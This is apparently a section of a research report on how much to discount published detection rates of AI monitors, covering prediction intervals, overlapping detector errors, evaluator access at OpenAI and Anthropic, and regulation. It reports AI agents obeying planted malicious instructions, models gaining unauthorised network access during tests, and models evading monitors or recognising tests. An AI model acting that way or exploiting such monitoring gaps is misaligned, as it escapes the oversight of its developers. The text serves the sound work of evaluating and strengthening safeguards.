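*PREDICTION LIMITS*, a software documentation page from the US standards agency NIST, gives the two-sided form of this formula. The 1 under the square root accounts for differences between settings, and the 1/*k* accounts for uncertainty about their average. The multiplier is larger than the usual 1.645 because five results give only a rough estimate of the spread.

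The bound is low mainly because the settings differ so much. Even with unlimited settings with the same average and spread, the bound would be only 55%. A lower bound for the average over many settings would be 70%, but the developer has to protect one particular setting.

Reasonable changes to the calculation move the bound by several points, and changes to the data can move it much further.

| Change | Lower bound for the next setting |
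|---|---|
| None | 38% |
| Use *k* − 2 degrees of freedom | 33% |
| Remove sampling error, with 100 bad cases per setting | 41% |
| Use plain percentages instead of log-odds | 50% |
| Ten settings with the same average and spread | 48% |
| Leave out the setting with the 60% rate | 57% |

*A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) proposed *k* − 2 degrees of freedom for predicting the effect in a new medical study, as a compromise between several earlier suggestions. Plain percentages are a poor choice here because the matching upper bound would be 114%. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* (Snell, Ensor and colleagues, 2017) recommends the log-odds scale for AUROC, because in its simulations AUROC values from different settings were closer to a bell curve on that scale. It did not test detection rates, which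 also have an upper limit. The last row shows how much leaving out one bad result can improve a paper's published figure.

### When the prediction is valid

The most important assumption is that the new setting resembles the five old ones. Higgins and colleagues express this as exchangeability, meaning that before seeing any results, nobody has grounds to expect a higher value in one setting than in another. If the agents in all five old settings were told to misbehave, but the developer is worried about agents that misbehave without being told to, the new setting is not exchangeable with the old ones. The true rate could then be well below 38%, by an amount the formula can't estimate.

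The calculation also assumes that the log-odds follow a bell curve across settings, and five results are too few to confirm this. A simpler check avoids the assumption. If the five tested settings and the new one are exchangeable, each of the six is equally likely to have the lowest rate, so there is a one in six chance that the new setting's rate is below 60%, the lowest so far. To be 95% sure that a new setting won't be worse than the worst one tested, a developer would need results from 19 settings.

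The same reasoning applies to the UK AI Security Institute's tests of one monitor, where the miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23% depending on the type of test case. A developer whose traffic clearly resembles one of these types should use the rate for that type. Otherwise it can put all the rates into the formula, or start from 23% and accept that the miss rate for a new type could be higher.

Even when the assumptions hold, a prediction from so few settings is rough. In simulations, 95% prediction intervals typically contain the new result 95% of the time when there are more than three studies, provided the calculation allows for uncertainty about the spread (Kronthaler and Held, 2025, *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method*). But that 95% is an average over many intervals. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues simulated sets of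 five studies with widely varying results (2026, *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*). With one method, about 60% of the intervals were so wide that they covered more than 99% of possible true results, while a few covered only 20% to 60%. A developer with one interval can't tell whether it is too wide or too narrow.

Knowledge from other cases can make the bound less extreme. Structural engineers often must judge the strength of concrete from a few samples. According to *Influence of prior information on the assessment of concrete strength*, the prediction method in the European design standard EN 1990 is conservative with so few because it uses no prior information, even though extensive earlier test results are available. If experience with many similar detectors showed that their log-odds usually vary between settings with a standard deviation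 of 0.6, the lower bound in the example would rise from 38% to 66%.

Another way to use experience is to compare published figures with later retests. Patel and colleagues' review of Epic's hospital models contains five such pairs. The retested AUROCs were on average 0.52 lower than the reported ones on the log-odds scale, with a standard deviation of 0.39, using the middle of Epic's range for the sepsis model. For a sixth Epic model with a reported AUROC of 0.85, this implies a retested value of about 0.77, with a lower bound of 0.57. Nobody appears to have assembled a comparable set of pairs for AI monitors. Existing retests of AI detectors changed such different things that their average would not mean much.

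### What a test with no misses proves

A perfect score provides no errors from which to calculate a discount, but the miss rate may still be well above zero. If a detector misses a share *p* of bad cases, its chance of catching *n* independent cases in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* for small *p*, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, a result called the rule of three.

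With no misses in 30 cases, the true miss rate could still be close to 10%, and with one miss it could be close to 15%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 cases without a miss.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers who see a report of zero side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. For a monitor, a thorough search means looking for misses without relying on the monitor itself.

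The 30 cases also have to be independent. Three scenarios reworded ten times each may provide little more evidence than three separate cases. Catching three out of three is compatible with a miss rate of 63%.

Some methods turn a small test into a formal guarantee, but the size of the test still limits how strong the guarantee can be. *What Can Be Enforced* (Ray, 2026) studies monitors that block an AI agent's action before it happens. One method sets the blocking threshold using the scores of known violations. If the threshold equals the lowest of *n* such scores, a new violation of the same kind has at most a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of scoring below it and being missed. A guarantee of at most 5% misses therefore needs at least 19 known violations.

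Ray had 35 violations and used about half of them to set the threshold. For all 23 language models he tried as monitors, the only way to meet the 5% target for missed violations was to block every request. At a 10% target, a monitor built on Google's Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of violations in testing, but it blocked 78% of the harmless requests.

### Why layered detectors do not multiply

Suppose a developer runs both a probe and a text monitor, and each misses 10% of bad cases. It is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that together they miss 1%. The correct calculation is

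joint miss rate = (probe's miss rate) × (share of the probe's misses that the monitor also misses).

If a probe and a text monitor each miss 10% of cases, they will both miss the same case 1% of the time only if their errors are independent. If the text monitor misses half of what the probe misses, the joint miss rate is 5%.

| Relation between the errors | Both detectors miss |
|---|---|
| They never miss the same case | 0% |
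| Independent | 1% |
| Half of the cases are easy and half are hard, with independent errors within each half | 2% |
| The monitor misses half of what the probe misses | 5% |
| They miss exactly the same cases | 10% |

In the third row, each detector catches every easy case and misses 20% of the hard ones. Both miss the same 4% of hard cases, or 2% of all cases. Differences in difficulty are therefore enough to make errors overlap, even if the detectors work in completely different ways. Ray makes the same point about monitors that block an action when any one of several judges flags it. The judges' separate error rates determine only a range for the joint rate, and here that range is 0% to 10%.

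Detectors with a common origin are likely to overlap even more. Visokay and colleagues considered two related detectors of AI-written text, the commercial Pangram 4 and an open version of Pangram. They concluded that their errors were too closely tied for Pangram 4 to count as independent evidence, so they used it only to check the error rates of the detectors in their main analysis. Two text monitors built on the same language model could have the same problem, however different their instructions are.

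A developer can measure the overlap by running both detectors on the same bad cases, but this takes a large test. If none of 100 cases gets past both, the joint miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three at 95% confidence. Confirming the 1% rate calculated by multiplying the detectors' separate miss rates would take about 300 cases, again with none getting past both.

The developer should also hold the total false alarm rate fixed when it compares one detector with two, as "Weak baselines" explains.

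### Matching the discount to the decision

The five settings in the example support several estimates of the detection rate, including an average of 85% and a lower bound of 38%. A developer should choose among them based on what it would lose if the estimate were wrong.

Recall the developer whose agents attempt 100 harmful actions over some period, of which human approval stops 80. Adding a detector is worthwhile if

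*d* · *B* · *L* > *f* · *N* · *C* + *R*.

The left side is the harm that the detector prevents, which is its detection rate *d* times the number *B* of harmful actions that currently get through times the average loss *L* from each. The right side is the false alarm rate *f* times the number *N* of harmless actions times the cost *C* of handling each false alarm, plus the running cost *R*.

Suppose that people miss 20 harmful actions, each causing a loss of $10,000. The detector also checks 50,000 harmless actions at a 1% false alarm rate, each false alarm costs $20 to handle, and running the detector costs $10,000. The total cost is then $20,000 and the detector prevents $200,000 times *d* in losses, so it pays for itself if it catches more than 10% of what people miss. The lower bound of 38% is well above this. Even if the detector did only half as well on the actions that people miss,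 it would still be worth adding, so the developer doesn't need a more precise estimate.

Now suppose that the developer could save $120,000 by dropping human approval and relying on the detector alone. After the detector's own costs, the saving is $100,000, which equals the loss from ten harmful actions. To break even, the detector would therefore have to catch at least 70 of the 100, ten fewer than human approval catches. Switching would gain the developer $150,000 if the detector caught 85% of them, but lose $320,000 if it caught 38%.

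The prediction formula also gives a probability of about 22% that the rate in the new setting is below 70%. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting a similar figure for medical treatments, the share of comparable settings in which a treatment would do meaningful good or harm. When a decision has a known break-even point, the probability that the rate falls below it is more useful than a bound.

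A 22% risk may be acceptable. Averaged over all the rates the formula allows, the detector would catch about 80%, so the developer would benefit on average. It might reasonably take the risk if it could withstand the loss and would notice a poor detection rate in time to restore human approval. But everyday operation reveals very little about missed cases (see "What a detector result measures and what a safety decision needs"), and some harm can't be undone. In those circumstances, the lower bound is a better guide than the average.

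Estimates of the harm from false alarms should include the value of the blocked work. Ray had a small AI agent attempt 949 tasks containing planted malicious instructions. Without a monitor, the agent carried out those instructions in 45 tasks. A strict monitor cut this to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's proposed actions, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. In one group of 560 tasks, the planted instructions never worked even without a monitor, yet the strict monitor blocked 85% of actions and the share completed fell from 26% to 16%.

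Blocking an action can also change what an agent does next. In a rerun of 389 of the tasks, the malicious instructions worked only without the strict monitor in 34 cases and only with it in 5. For a more lenient monitor, the numbers were 29 and 22, so it prevented only slightly more attacks than it caused. A test on fixed transcripts can't measure this effect. Before relying on a monitor that blocks actions, a developer should run its agents with and without the monitor and compare how much harm they do and how much work they complete.

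### When a small local test is worth more than a discount

A developer can often replace most of this calculation by testing the detector on a few cases of its own. If the developer collects 20 bad cases that are representative of its traffic and the detector catches 17, the one-sided 95% lower bound for the detection rate is 66%, compared with 38% from the five other settings. Even five local cases, all caught, would give a bound of 55%. Results from other settings are much less informative, even if each setting has many cases, because the developer doesn't know how much its own setting differs from them.

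Ray's results for Llama Guard 3, a version of Meta's guard model, show what a local test can reveal. In a hand-picked set of agent actions, the model flagged 85% of the violations and 9% of the harmless actions. On a test based on AgentDojo, a public benchmark for agents, it flagged 54% of 35 malicious instructions and 10% of harmless ones. The false alarm rate barely changed, so a different threshold can't explain the drop in detection. Ray says the drop occurred because Llama Guard's categories of harmful content only partly match the rules that agents can break.

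Thirty-five cases are few, and the 95% interval for the lower rate runs from 38% to 70%. But if the true rate on these instructions were 85%, the chance of a result this low would be less than one in ten thousand. A developer who had seen only the 85% figure would have needed to subtract 31 points to get the lower rate, and would have had no reason to choose that number. The AgentDojo test used only the text of the instructions, without the actions or the surrounding record, so an agent developer would still need to test Llama Guard on logs from its own agents.

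Local tests can also show where a detector is good enough. When Visokay and colleagues tested an AI-text detector called Binoculars on text in several languages, it caught only 15% of the AI-written text that wasn't in English. So they used it only on English pages and used another detector for the rest.

The main difficulty is finding the bad cases. A developer with ten confirmed incidents can use them to measure a detector or to improve it, and there is now some evidence on how much improvement to expect. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) trained probes on one to ten bad examples and either equally few harmless ones or hundreds more. Using the larger number of harmless examples raised the average AUROC of the best five probes by 0.045 for spam emails and 0.055 for dishonest answers. Adding imitations of the bad examples written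 by a language model helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but adding too many made the probes worse.

These results cover how to train a probe but not how to measure its performance. Tyagi and Heimersheim could measure their probes' performance only because they had a separate test set with many more bad examples, which a developer with ten incidents does not have. The improvement also did not carry over to every dataset. With the extra harmless examples, the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate rose by 9 points on emails but fell by 3 points on spam text messages.

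If the developer trains on all ten incidents, it has none left for testing. If it keeps all ten for testing and the detector catches every one, the miss rate could still be as high as 26%. One compromise is to train on nine incidents, test on the tenth, and repeat this until each incident has been the test case once. This tests the training method fairly, but ten results still can't rule out a high miss rate.

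If there are no incidents, the developer has to stage some, and "Whether the test cases represent real failures" describes the problems with that. Staging them in the developer's own software, with its own tools and users' requests, at least removes some of the differences between a published test and actual use.

### Objections to discounting

Subtracting a fixed amount, such as 20 points, from every published detection rate would penalize careful testing. Suppose one team tunes its detector on the test set and reports 95%, while another tests an equally good detector on fresh cases from several settings and reports 80%. The flat discount would put the first detector at 75% and the second at 60%, which would give every team a reason to test less carefully. The corrections above avoid this if the regulator applies each one only where the problem it addresses exists. A team that chose its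 variant on separate data would then lose nothing for selection, and a team that reports results from 19 settings would get a much narrower predicted range than one that reports five.

Many of the inputs are also guesses. Nobody knows exactly how many variants a team tried, how closely their errors were correlated or whether a new setting resembles the old ones. Some medical researchers avoid prediction intervals for this reason. One team had pooled a few small, varied studies of a cancer drug. Its *Response to commentary on "pembrolizumab in gestational trophoblastic neoplasia"* argued that such an interval could run from nearly 0% to nearly 100% and would confuse readers more than it helped them.

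But using the published figure unchanged is also a guess that the right discount is zero. And an interval that wide is useful to somebody thinking of removing a safeguard, because it shows that the evidence can't support removing it. A developer can deal with doubtful inputs by varying them and checking whether the decision changes. In the example, every lower bound in the table, from 33% to 57%, is above the 10% needed to add the detector and below the 70% needed to drop human approval.

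Cautious estimates may also lead developers to reject useful safeguards. If the developer in the example left out the detector because it assumed the detector would catch nothing, and the true rate was 80%, it would save $20,000 but suffer $160,000 in avoidable losses. An estimate can easily become too cautious by accident when somebody takes the pessimistic end of the range at every step. If three independent corrections each have a 5% chance of being too small, the chance that all three are too small is only about one in 8,000. It is better to use the most likely value for each correction, carry the uncertainty through to the end and apply caution once, when making the decision. For decisions about adding a safeguard, the average is usually the right estimate.

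No percentage discount is justified when a detector has to catch a kind of failure nobody has seen, or when the monitored system or its users may adapt to the detector. All the methods in this section, including Ray's guarantee, depend on future bad cases resembling past ones. Subtracting 30 or 50 points would only give the false impression that somebody had measured the risk.

The developer should then work out what would happen if the detector caught nothing. In the example, dropping human approval would let all 100 harmful actions through and cost $1 million. If that is too much, the developer needs safeguards that don't depend on detection. Ray points out that software can enforce some rules exactly, such as a daily limit on payments to any one recipient, because checking them takes arithmetic rather than judgement. With such a limit, the developer knows the most an agent can send to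 one recipient in a day, whether or not the detector catches the payments.

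## What developers and regulators ask of monitor evidence

When a company relies on a monitor, a mistake can harm people outside the company, so outsiders also have reason to judge the evidence. How well they can judge it depends on what the company measures, how much it lets them see and what the law requires it to disclose.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic check their monitors

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its internal monitoring is layered, starting with probes and ending with people. The company said it tests this monitoring by running it on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, auditing current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people deliberately look for weaknesses.

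These tests make up for some of each other's faults. Recorded incidents are real, but they make the monitor look better than it is if it found most of them itself. Testers can run as many simulated attacks as they like, but the attacks are staged. An audit uses the right traffic but will rarely turn up a missed case. Red-teaming can expose a serious weakness without showing how often it matters in ordinary use. Readers need the results of each test separately, because a single average detection rate would depend mostly on how many cases of each type the testers happened to include.

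OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers monitoring alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. It discusses two limits of the fixed tests: whether the results carry over to real use, and whether models recognise that they are being tested.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less effective as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore been developing tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. The company already runs monitors based on these tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough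 to be a primary line of defence.

It makes sense to use activation-based monitors only alongside other safeguards while their accuracy is uncertain, but developers may not always have that option. If text monitors get worse, developers will depend more on activation-based ones, whether or not anyone has shown by then that they work.

Even an excellent detector cannot catch incidents in transcripts it is not run on. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts in which models had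 internet access. Staff noticed the missing set in August while assembling material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and found a fourth incident in it.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

This is reassuring about coverage but provides less evidence about detection. There were only four known incidents, and catching all four is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate as high as 53%. All four came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they may count for fewer than four independent cases. The first scan also discarded 98% of the transcripts, so Claude never reviewed any incident that lacked the signs the scan looked for.

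### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment is low. The argument has eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment that Anthropic knows about or that appear only in some contexts. Evidence about monitors matters mostly for the claim about safeguards.

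In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

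So METR accepted the conclusion but relied little on the monitors in doing so. An argument from limited capabilities gets weaker as models become more capable, and the evidence about monitors would then have to support a conclusion that it has not supported so far.

METR had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made it think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a rare direct observation of how withholding evidence changes a reader's opinion of a monitor, but it is only one case, and the review does not quantify the difference. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since details of a monitor's failures could help someone exploit them, but a reader of the public version would still have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

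Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they assessed the company's reasoning but did not run its monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

Redactions played a much larger part in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was about the pace of research, not monitoring. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR had kept the right to disclose the removal, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can't check the redacted evidence, but they can see how much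 of the conclusion depends on it.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) found gaps in the company's monitoring of internal agents. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

### Apollo Research's proposal to test named claims

Until recently, outside evaluators usually got a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that evaluators with this access can't tell whether a company's monitors cover all of its deployments or what the company does when a monitor flags something. Apollo, which studies AI systems that might work covertly against their developers, wants evaluators to work inside the company with an employee's access. Under Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*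 (2026), their job is to verify or falsify the developer's own safety claims.

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, apply this to monitors. They propose six claims, including these three:

- **Coverage:** monitors run in every setting where the company uses AI internally.
- **Capability:** the monitors would detect a rogue internal deployment, meaning roughly an AI system running inside the company outside its control.
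- **Trust:** the monitors themselves are trusted. This needs checking because companies often build monitors from their own internal models.

The proposal also asks whether the company would disclose an incident appropriately. It leaves out sandboxes and blocking, which limit damage in other ways.

Splitting the evidence this way is useful because the claims need very different tests. A single unmonitored group of agents is enough to disprove the coverage claim, and an evaluator with access to the company's systems can look for one. Such a search could find something like Anthropic's overlooked transcripts. The capability claim is much harder to test because it concerns an event that may never have happened at the company. Evaluators have to stage the event, and working inside the company doesn't make staged cases more representative. An embedded evaluator is therefore most useful for checking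 coverage and selective reporting, and least useful for checking whether the test cases resemble real failures.

OpenAI has agreed to a trial in which six evaluators will work inside the company for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). One of the evaluators' four questions is whether reasoning relevant to subversion would be detectable. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work.

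Four months may be too short, since monitors and models both keep changing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessments that cover the monitoring of internal agents, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organisations, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that they also check public measurements of how well the company oversees its agents.

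These arrangements are voluntary, and an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. Apollo also offers a monitoring product, so it has a commercial interest in how people think about monitors. It warns that embedded evaluations may not achieve much if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight.

### What the US polygraph review did with doubtful evidence

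Governments have had to judge lie detectors before. A polygraph records bodily responses while a person answers questions. After allegations of spying at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, the US Department of Energy ordered polygraph tests for scientists in similar positions. At the request of Congress, the department then asked the National Research Council, which advised the government on science, whether the tests worked. *The Limits of the Polygraph*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology* by people who worked on the Council's 2003 study, summarises that study.

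The committee looked for every relevant study, published or not, and judged all but a few to be of low quality. In studies of specific incidents, polygraphs could tell lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection" when subjects had no training in beating the test. Accuracy varied widely between studies, and the committee couldn't determine why.

It concluded that the published accuracies were almost certainly too high. In laboratory studies, the procedures, people and situations varied much less than in real investigations, and the liars had little at stake. Field studies often included examiners who already knew the evidence, and cases whose outcome the polygraph test had affected. If a suspect fails the test, is pressed about it and confesses, the study gains a confirmed liar whom the test caught. A liar who passes is less likely to face that pressure or confess,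 so the case may never enter the study. Incident records can overstate an AI monitor's accuracy in the same way.

The committee could not reliably calculate a discount. Instead, it assumed an accuracy higher than the research supported and worked out what would happen if 10,000 people took the test.

| Who takes the test | How the test is set | Guilty people who fail | Innocent people who fail | Share of failures who are guilty |
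|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees, 10 of them spies | To catch 80% of the guilty | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Employees, 10 of them spies | To protect the innocent | 2 | 39 | 5% |
| Suspects, 5,000 of them guilty | To catch 80% of the guilty | 4,000 | 800 | 83% |
| Suspects, 5,000 of them guilty | To protect the innocent | 1,000 | 19 | 98% |

The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for screening employees. This conclusion doesn't require knowing the test's true accuracy, because a test that is inadequate even when its accuracy is overestimated is also inadequate at its true accuracy. A regulator can use the same reasoning to reject a monitor as the main safeguard, but not to approve one, because a monitor that passes on an overestimate may still be inadequate.

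The conclusion also depended on how a failed test affects people. Investigating 1,606 employees to find 8 spies is expensive and puts innocent people's careers at risk. Having a second model read 1,606 flagged transcripts is cheap and puts no one's career at risk, so an AI monitor with the polygraph's error rates could still be a useful first screen.

The committee also distinguished between validity, meaning that the results are accurate, and utility, meaning that the test does some good, such as deterring people or prompting confessions. This distinction applies more directly to monitors. The committee thought the polygraph probably had some utility, but people sometimes cited the confessions as proof of accuracy. Similarly, a list of incidents that a monitor has caught shows that the monitor is useful but is not enough to establish its detection rate. The committee worried most that overconfidence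 in the polygraph would lead agencies to relax other security measures.

### The case against Workado

In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive advertising, brought a case against Workado, an Arizona company that advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the Commission's complaint, independent testing found that the tool was 53% accurate on general-purpose text, little better than chance. Workado had told customers that it developed the tool using varied material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The Commission alleged that the underlying model had been trained or tuned to work only on academic writing.

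A tool could score 98% on academic writing and 53% on everything else. The 98% figure would then be correct for academic writing but misleading because the company applied it more widely, which is the usual problem with test cases. An accuracy figure alone also doesn't show how often a tool mistakes human writing for AI writing, or the reverse. With equal numbers of human and AI texts, a tool could score 53% by labelling nearly everything human or nearly everything AI-written, but only the second would lead to many false accusations.

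The final order, from August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about the effectiveness of such products unless it has "competent and reliable" evidence when it makes them. The company must also keep that evidence and notify customers. The order does not prescribe sample sizes or test designs, so what evidence qualifies is open to dispute.

The case is a narrow precedent for AI safety because it concerned claims that a company made to sell a product. A developer that privately relies on an inflated figure when it removes a safeguard has made no such claims. The Commission also acted only after customers had used the tool. That delay is tolerable for a text checker, but action could come too late for a monitor meant to prevent a disaster.

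### What laws and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose AI to models that it classes as posing a systemic risk. Developers of these models must evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined.

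Signatories to the code's safety chapter commit to "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations", which should be rigorous enough that the results hold outside the test and others can reproduce them. They also commit to using "adequately qualified independent external evaluators", unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody suitable. Safeguards, which may include monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them.

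One provision of the code addresses selective reporting by having companies give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more on request. Five samples are too few to establish an error rate, but a reader would quickly notice if the test cases were absurdly easy, and random selection keeps the company from picking the most flattering ones.

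California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million that have trained models with very large amounts of computing power. They must publish a framework that includes their approach to using third parties to assess "the effectiveness of mitigations of catastrophic risks". When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company could apparently comply by stating that no outside evaluators took part.

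SB 53 also prohibits any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or how the developer manages it. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances." This probably protects a developer that unknowingly quotes an inflated detection rate from somebody else's paper, but it gives less protection to one whose own unpublished tests had contradicted the figure. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so a monitor for ordinary agent mistakes would mostly fall outside that definition.

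Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. These incidents include a model using "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Developers must therefore report some monitoring failures, but failures that nobody notices will go unreported.

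These duties might not last. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked draft federal bill, written by Anthropic, that would have overridden significant parts of state law.

The US agency NIST published a voluntary risk management framework in 2023. It advises organisations to document their test sets and metrics, show that a system performs well under "conditions similar to deployment setting(s)", and document the limits on how far results apply beyond the conditions in which they developed the system. This is close to what a developer needs to know about a detector, although the framework doesn't define how similar the conditions must be.

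The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s 2025 principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse are more specific about the order of work. A developer first states what its safeguards have to achieve and how they are meant to achieve it. It then gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans how to reassess them after release, and justifies its conclusion. Writing down the requirement first makes it harder to adjust it later to fit the result. AISI also has a team that stress-tests monitors for AI agents.

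None of these documents sets a minimum detection rate or a maximum false alarm rate for a monitor. A single number would be hard to justify because the required rate depends heavily on a company's other safeguards. But the documents also largely let companies choose which tests to run and which results to rely on.

### What stricter evidence rules would fix

Regulators could ask for more. Each requirement in the table deals with some causes of overstatement and leaves others alone.

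| Requirement | Distortion it removes or reduces | What remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed test sets | Contamination and tuning on the test | Unrepresentative cases, wrong labels | New cases for each round |
| Registered test plans | Changing the measure or threshold after seeing results | Poorly chosen plans | Delay and less flexibility |
| Full lists of tests run | Reporting only the best result | Tests that nobody ran | Disclosure of weaknesses |
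| Independent testing | The inventor's favourable choices | Doubts about staged cases | Access, money, scarce experts |
| Incident reporting | Reliance on staged cases alone | Incidents that nobody noticed | Investigation and publicity |

Suppose a regulator wants proof from a sealed test set that a monitor catches more than 80% of bad cases, and the monitor actually catches 85%. The set needs about 500 bad cases to have a 90% chance of showing that the rate is above 80% at the usual 95% confidence. If the regulator retires each set after use, every new round of testing needs another 500.

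Somebody also has to label the test cases, and Apollo Research's *A scalable monitoring research agenda* (2026) describes why this is difficult. For some failures, a program can check whether the agent did the forbidden thing. For the rest, Apollo uses other monitors to label the data, so it needs a good monitor to build one. It partly gets around this by giving the labelling monitor information that the deployed one won't have, such as how the test case was made. This should improve the labels, but a sealed set produced that way would still contain mistakes that no outsider could inspect.

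To test a probe on sealed cases, someone has to run them through the company's own model, on the company's computers. If the company sees the cases, the set can't be used as a sealed test again. Avoiding this requires an outsider to run the test inside the company, so a rule about sealed sets may not work without such embedded evaluators.

In a useful registered test plan, the testers state in advance which cases they will use, who will label them, where they will set the threshold, and whether they will count whole transcripts or single turns. That last choice can matter a great deal, as it did for the hospital sepsis alarm. They should also state what result would change the company's decision.

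Anthropic has done something similar for its safeguards against misuse. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves a February 2026 goal to build an internal method for finding weaknesses in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers. The method had to match everything that participants in Anthropic's public reward programme had found. In October, the company announced that it had met the goal, after a comparison with reward programmes for its biological weapons classifiers. Because the original wording is public, readers can see that it also mentioned chemical weapons and can ask about them. But Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had met it.

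**A full list of the tests run** helps a regulator judge whether a monitor passed by luck. Suppose the pass mark is 80% on a test with 100 bad cases, and a company's monitor really catches 75%. It has about a 15% chance of passing. If the company tests ten equally good versions on ten separate sets of cases, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 80%. A regulator who sees only the pass will approve the monitor. With all ten results, the regulator would find that the versions caught about 750 of 1,000 bad cases, which gives an interval of roughly 72% to 78%, below the pass mark. The full list removes the bias from reporting only passes and lets the regulator use the failed tests as evidence.

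REFORMS already asks scientists to report every model they trained. Companies will object that such a list shows competitors and attackers where their monitors are weak. That is a fair objection to publishing the list, but a weaker one to giving it to a regulator in confidence. Enforcement is harder, because a company can leave out an informal trial or call it debugging. Automatic logs would help, especially where AI agents build and test hundreds of variants, because a program can record every run without relying on anyone's memory.

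**Independent testing.** An outsider has less reason than the developer to choose a weak baseline or a convenient threshold, but the benefit depends on what the outsider can examine. METR could judge Anthropic's risk report better than the public could because it had the internal version, but reading a company's account of its tests falls well short of repeating them. A regulator that asks only for "third-party involvement" might get either a review of the company's account or a repeat of its tests. It should specify whether the outsiders run the monitor, who chooses the cases, who pays, and whether the company can stop publication.

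**Incident reporting** is the only requirement on the list that produces evidence of real failures. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, is a voluntary version that launched with six reports. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the procedure. Any employee can flag a suspected case for review. The company aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases take longer. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that there was no industry-wide framework with explicit disclosure standards.

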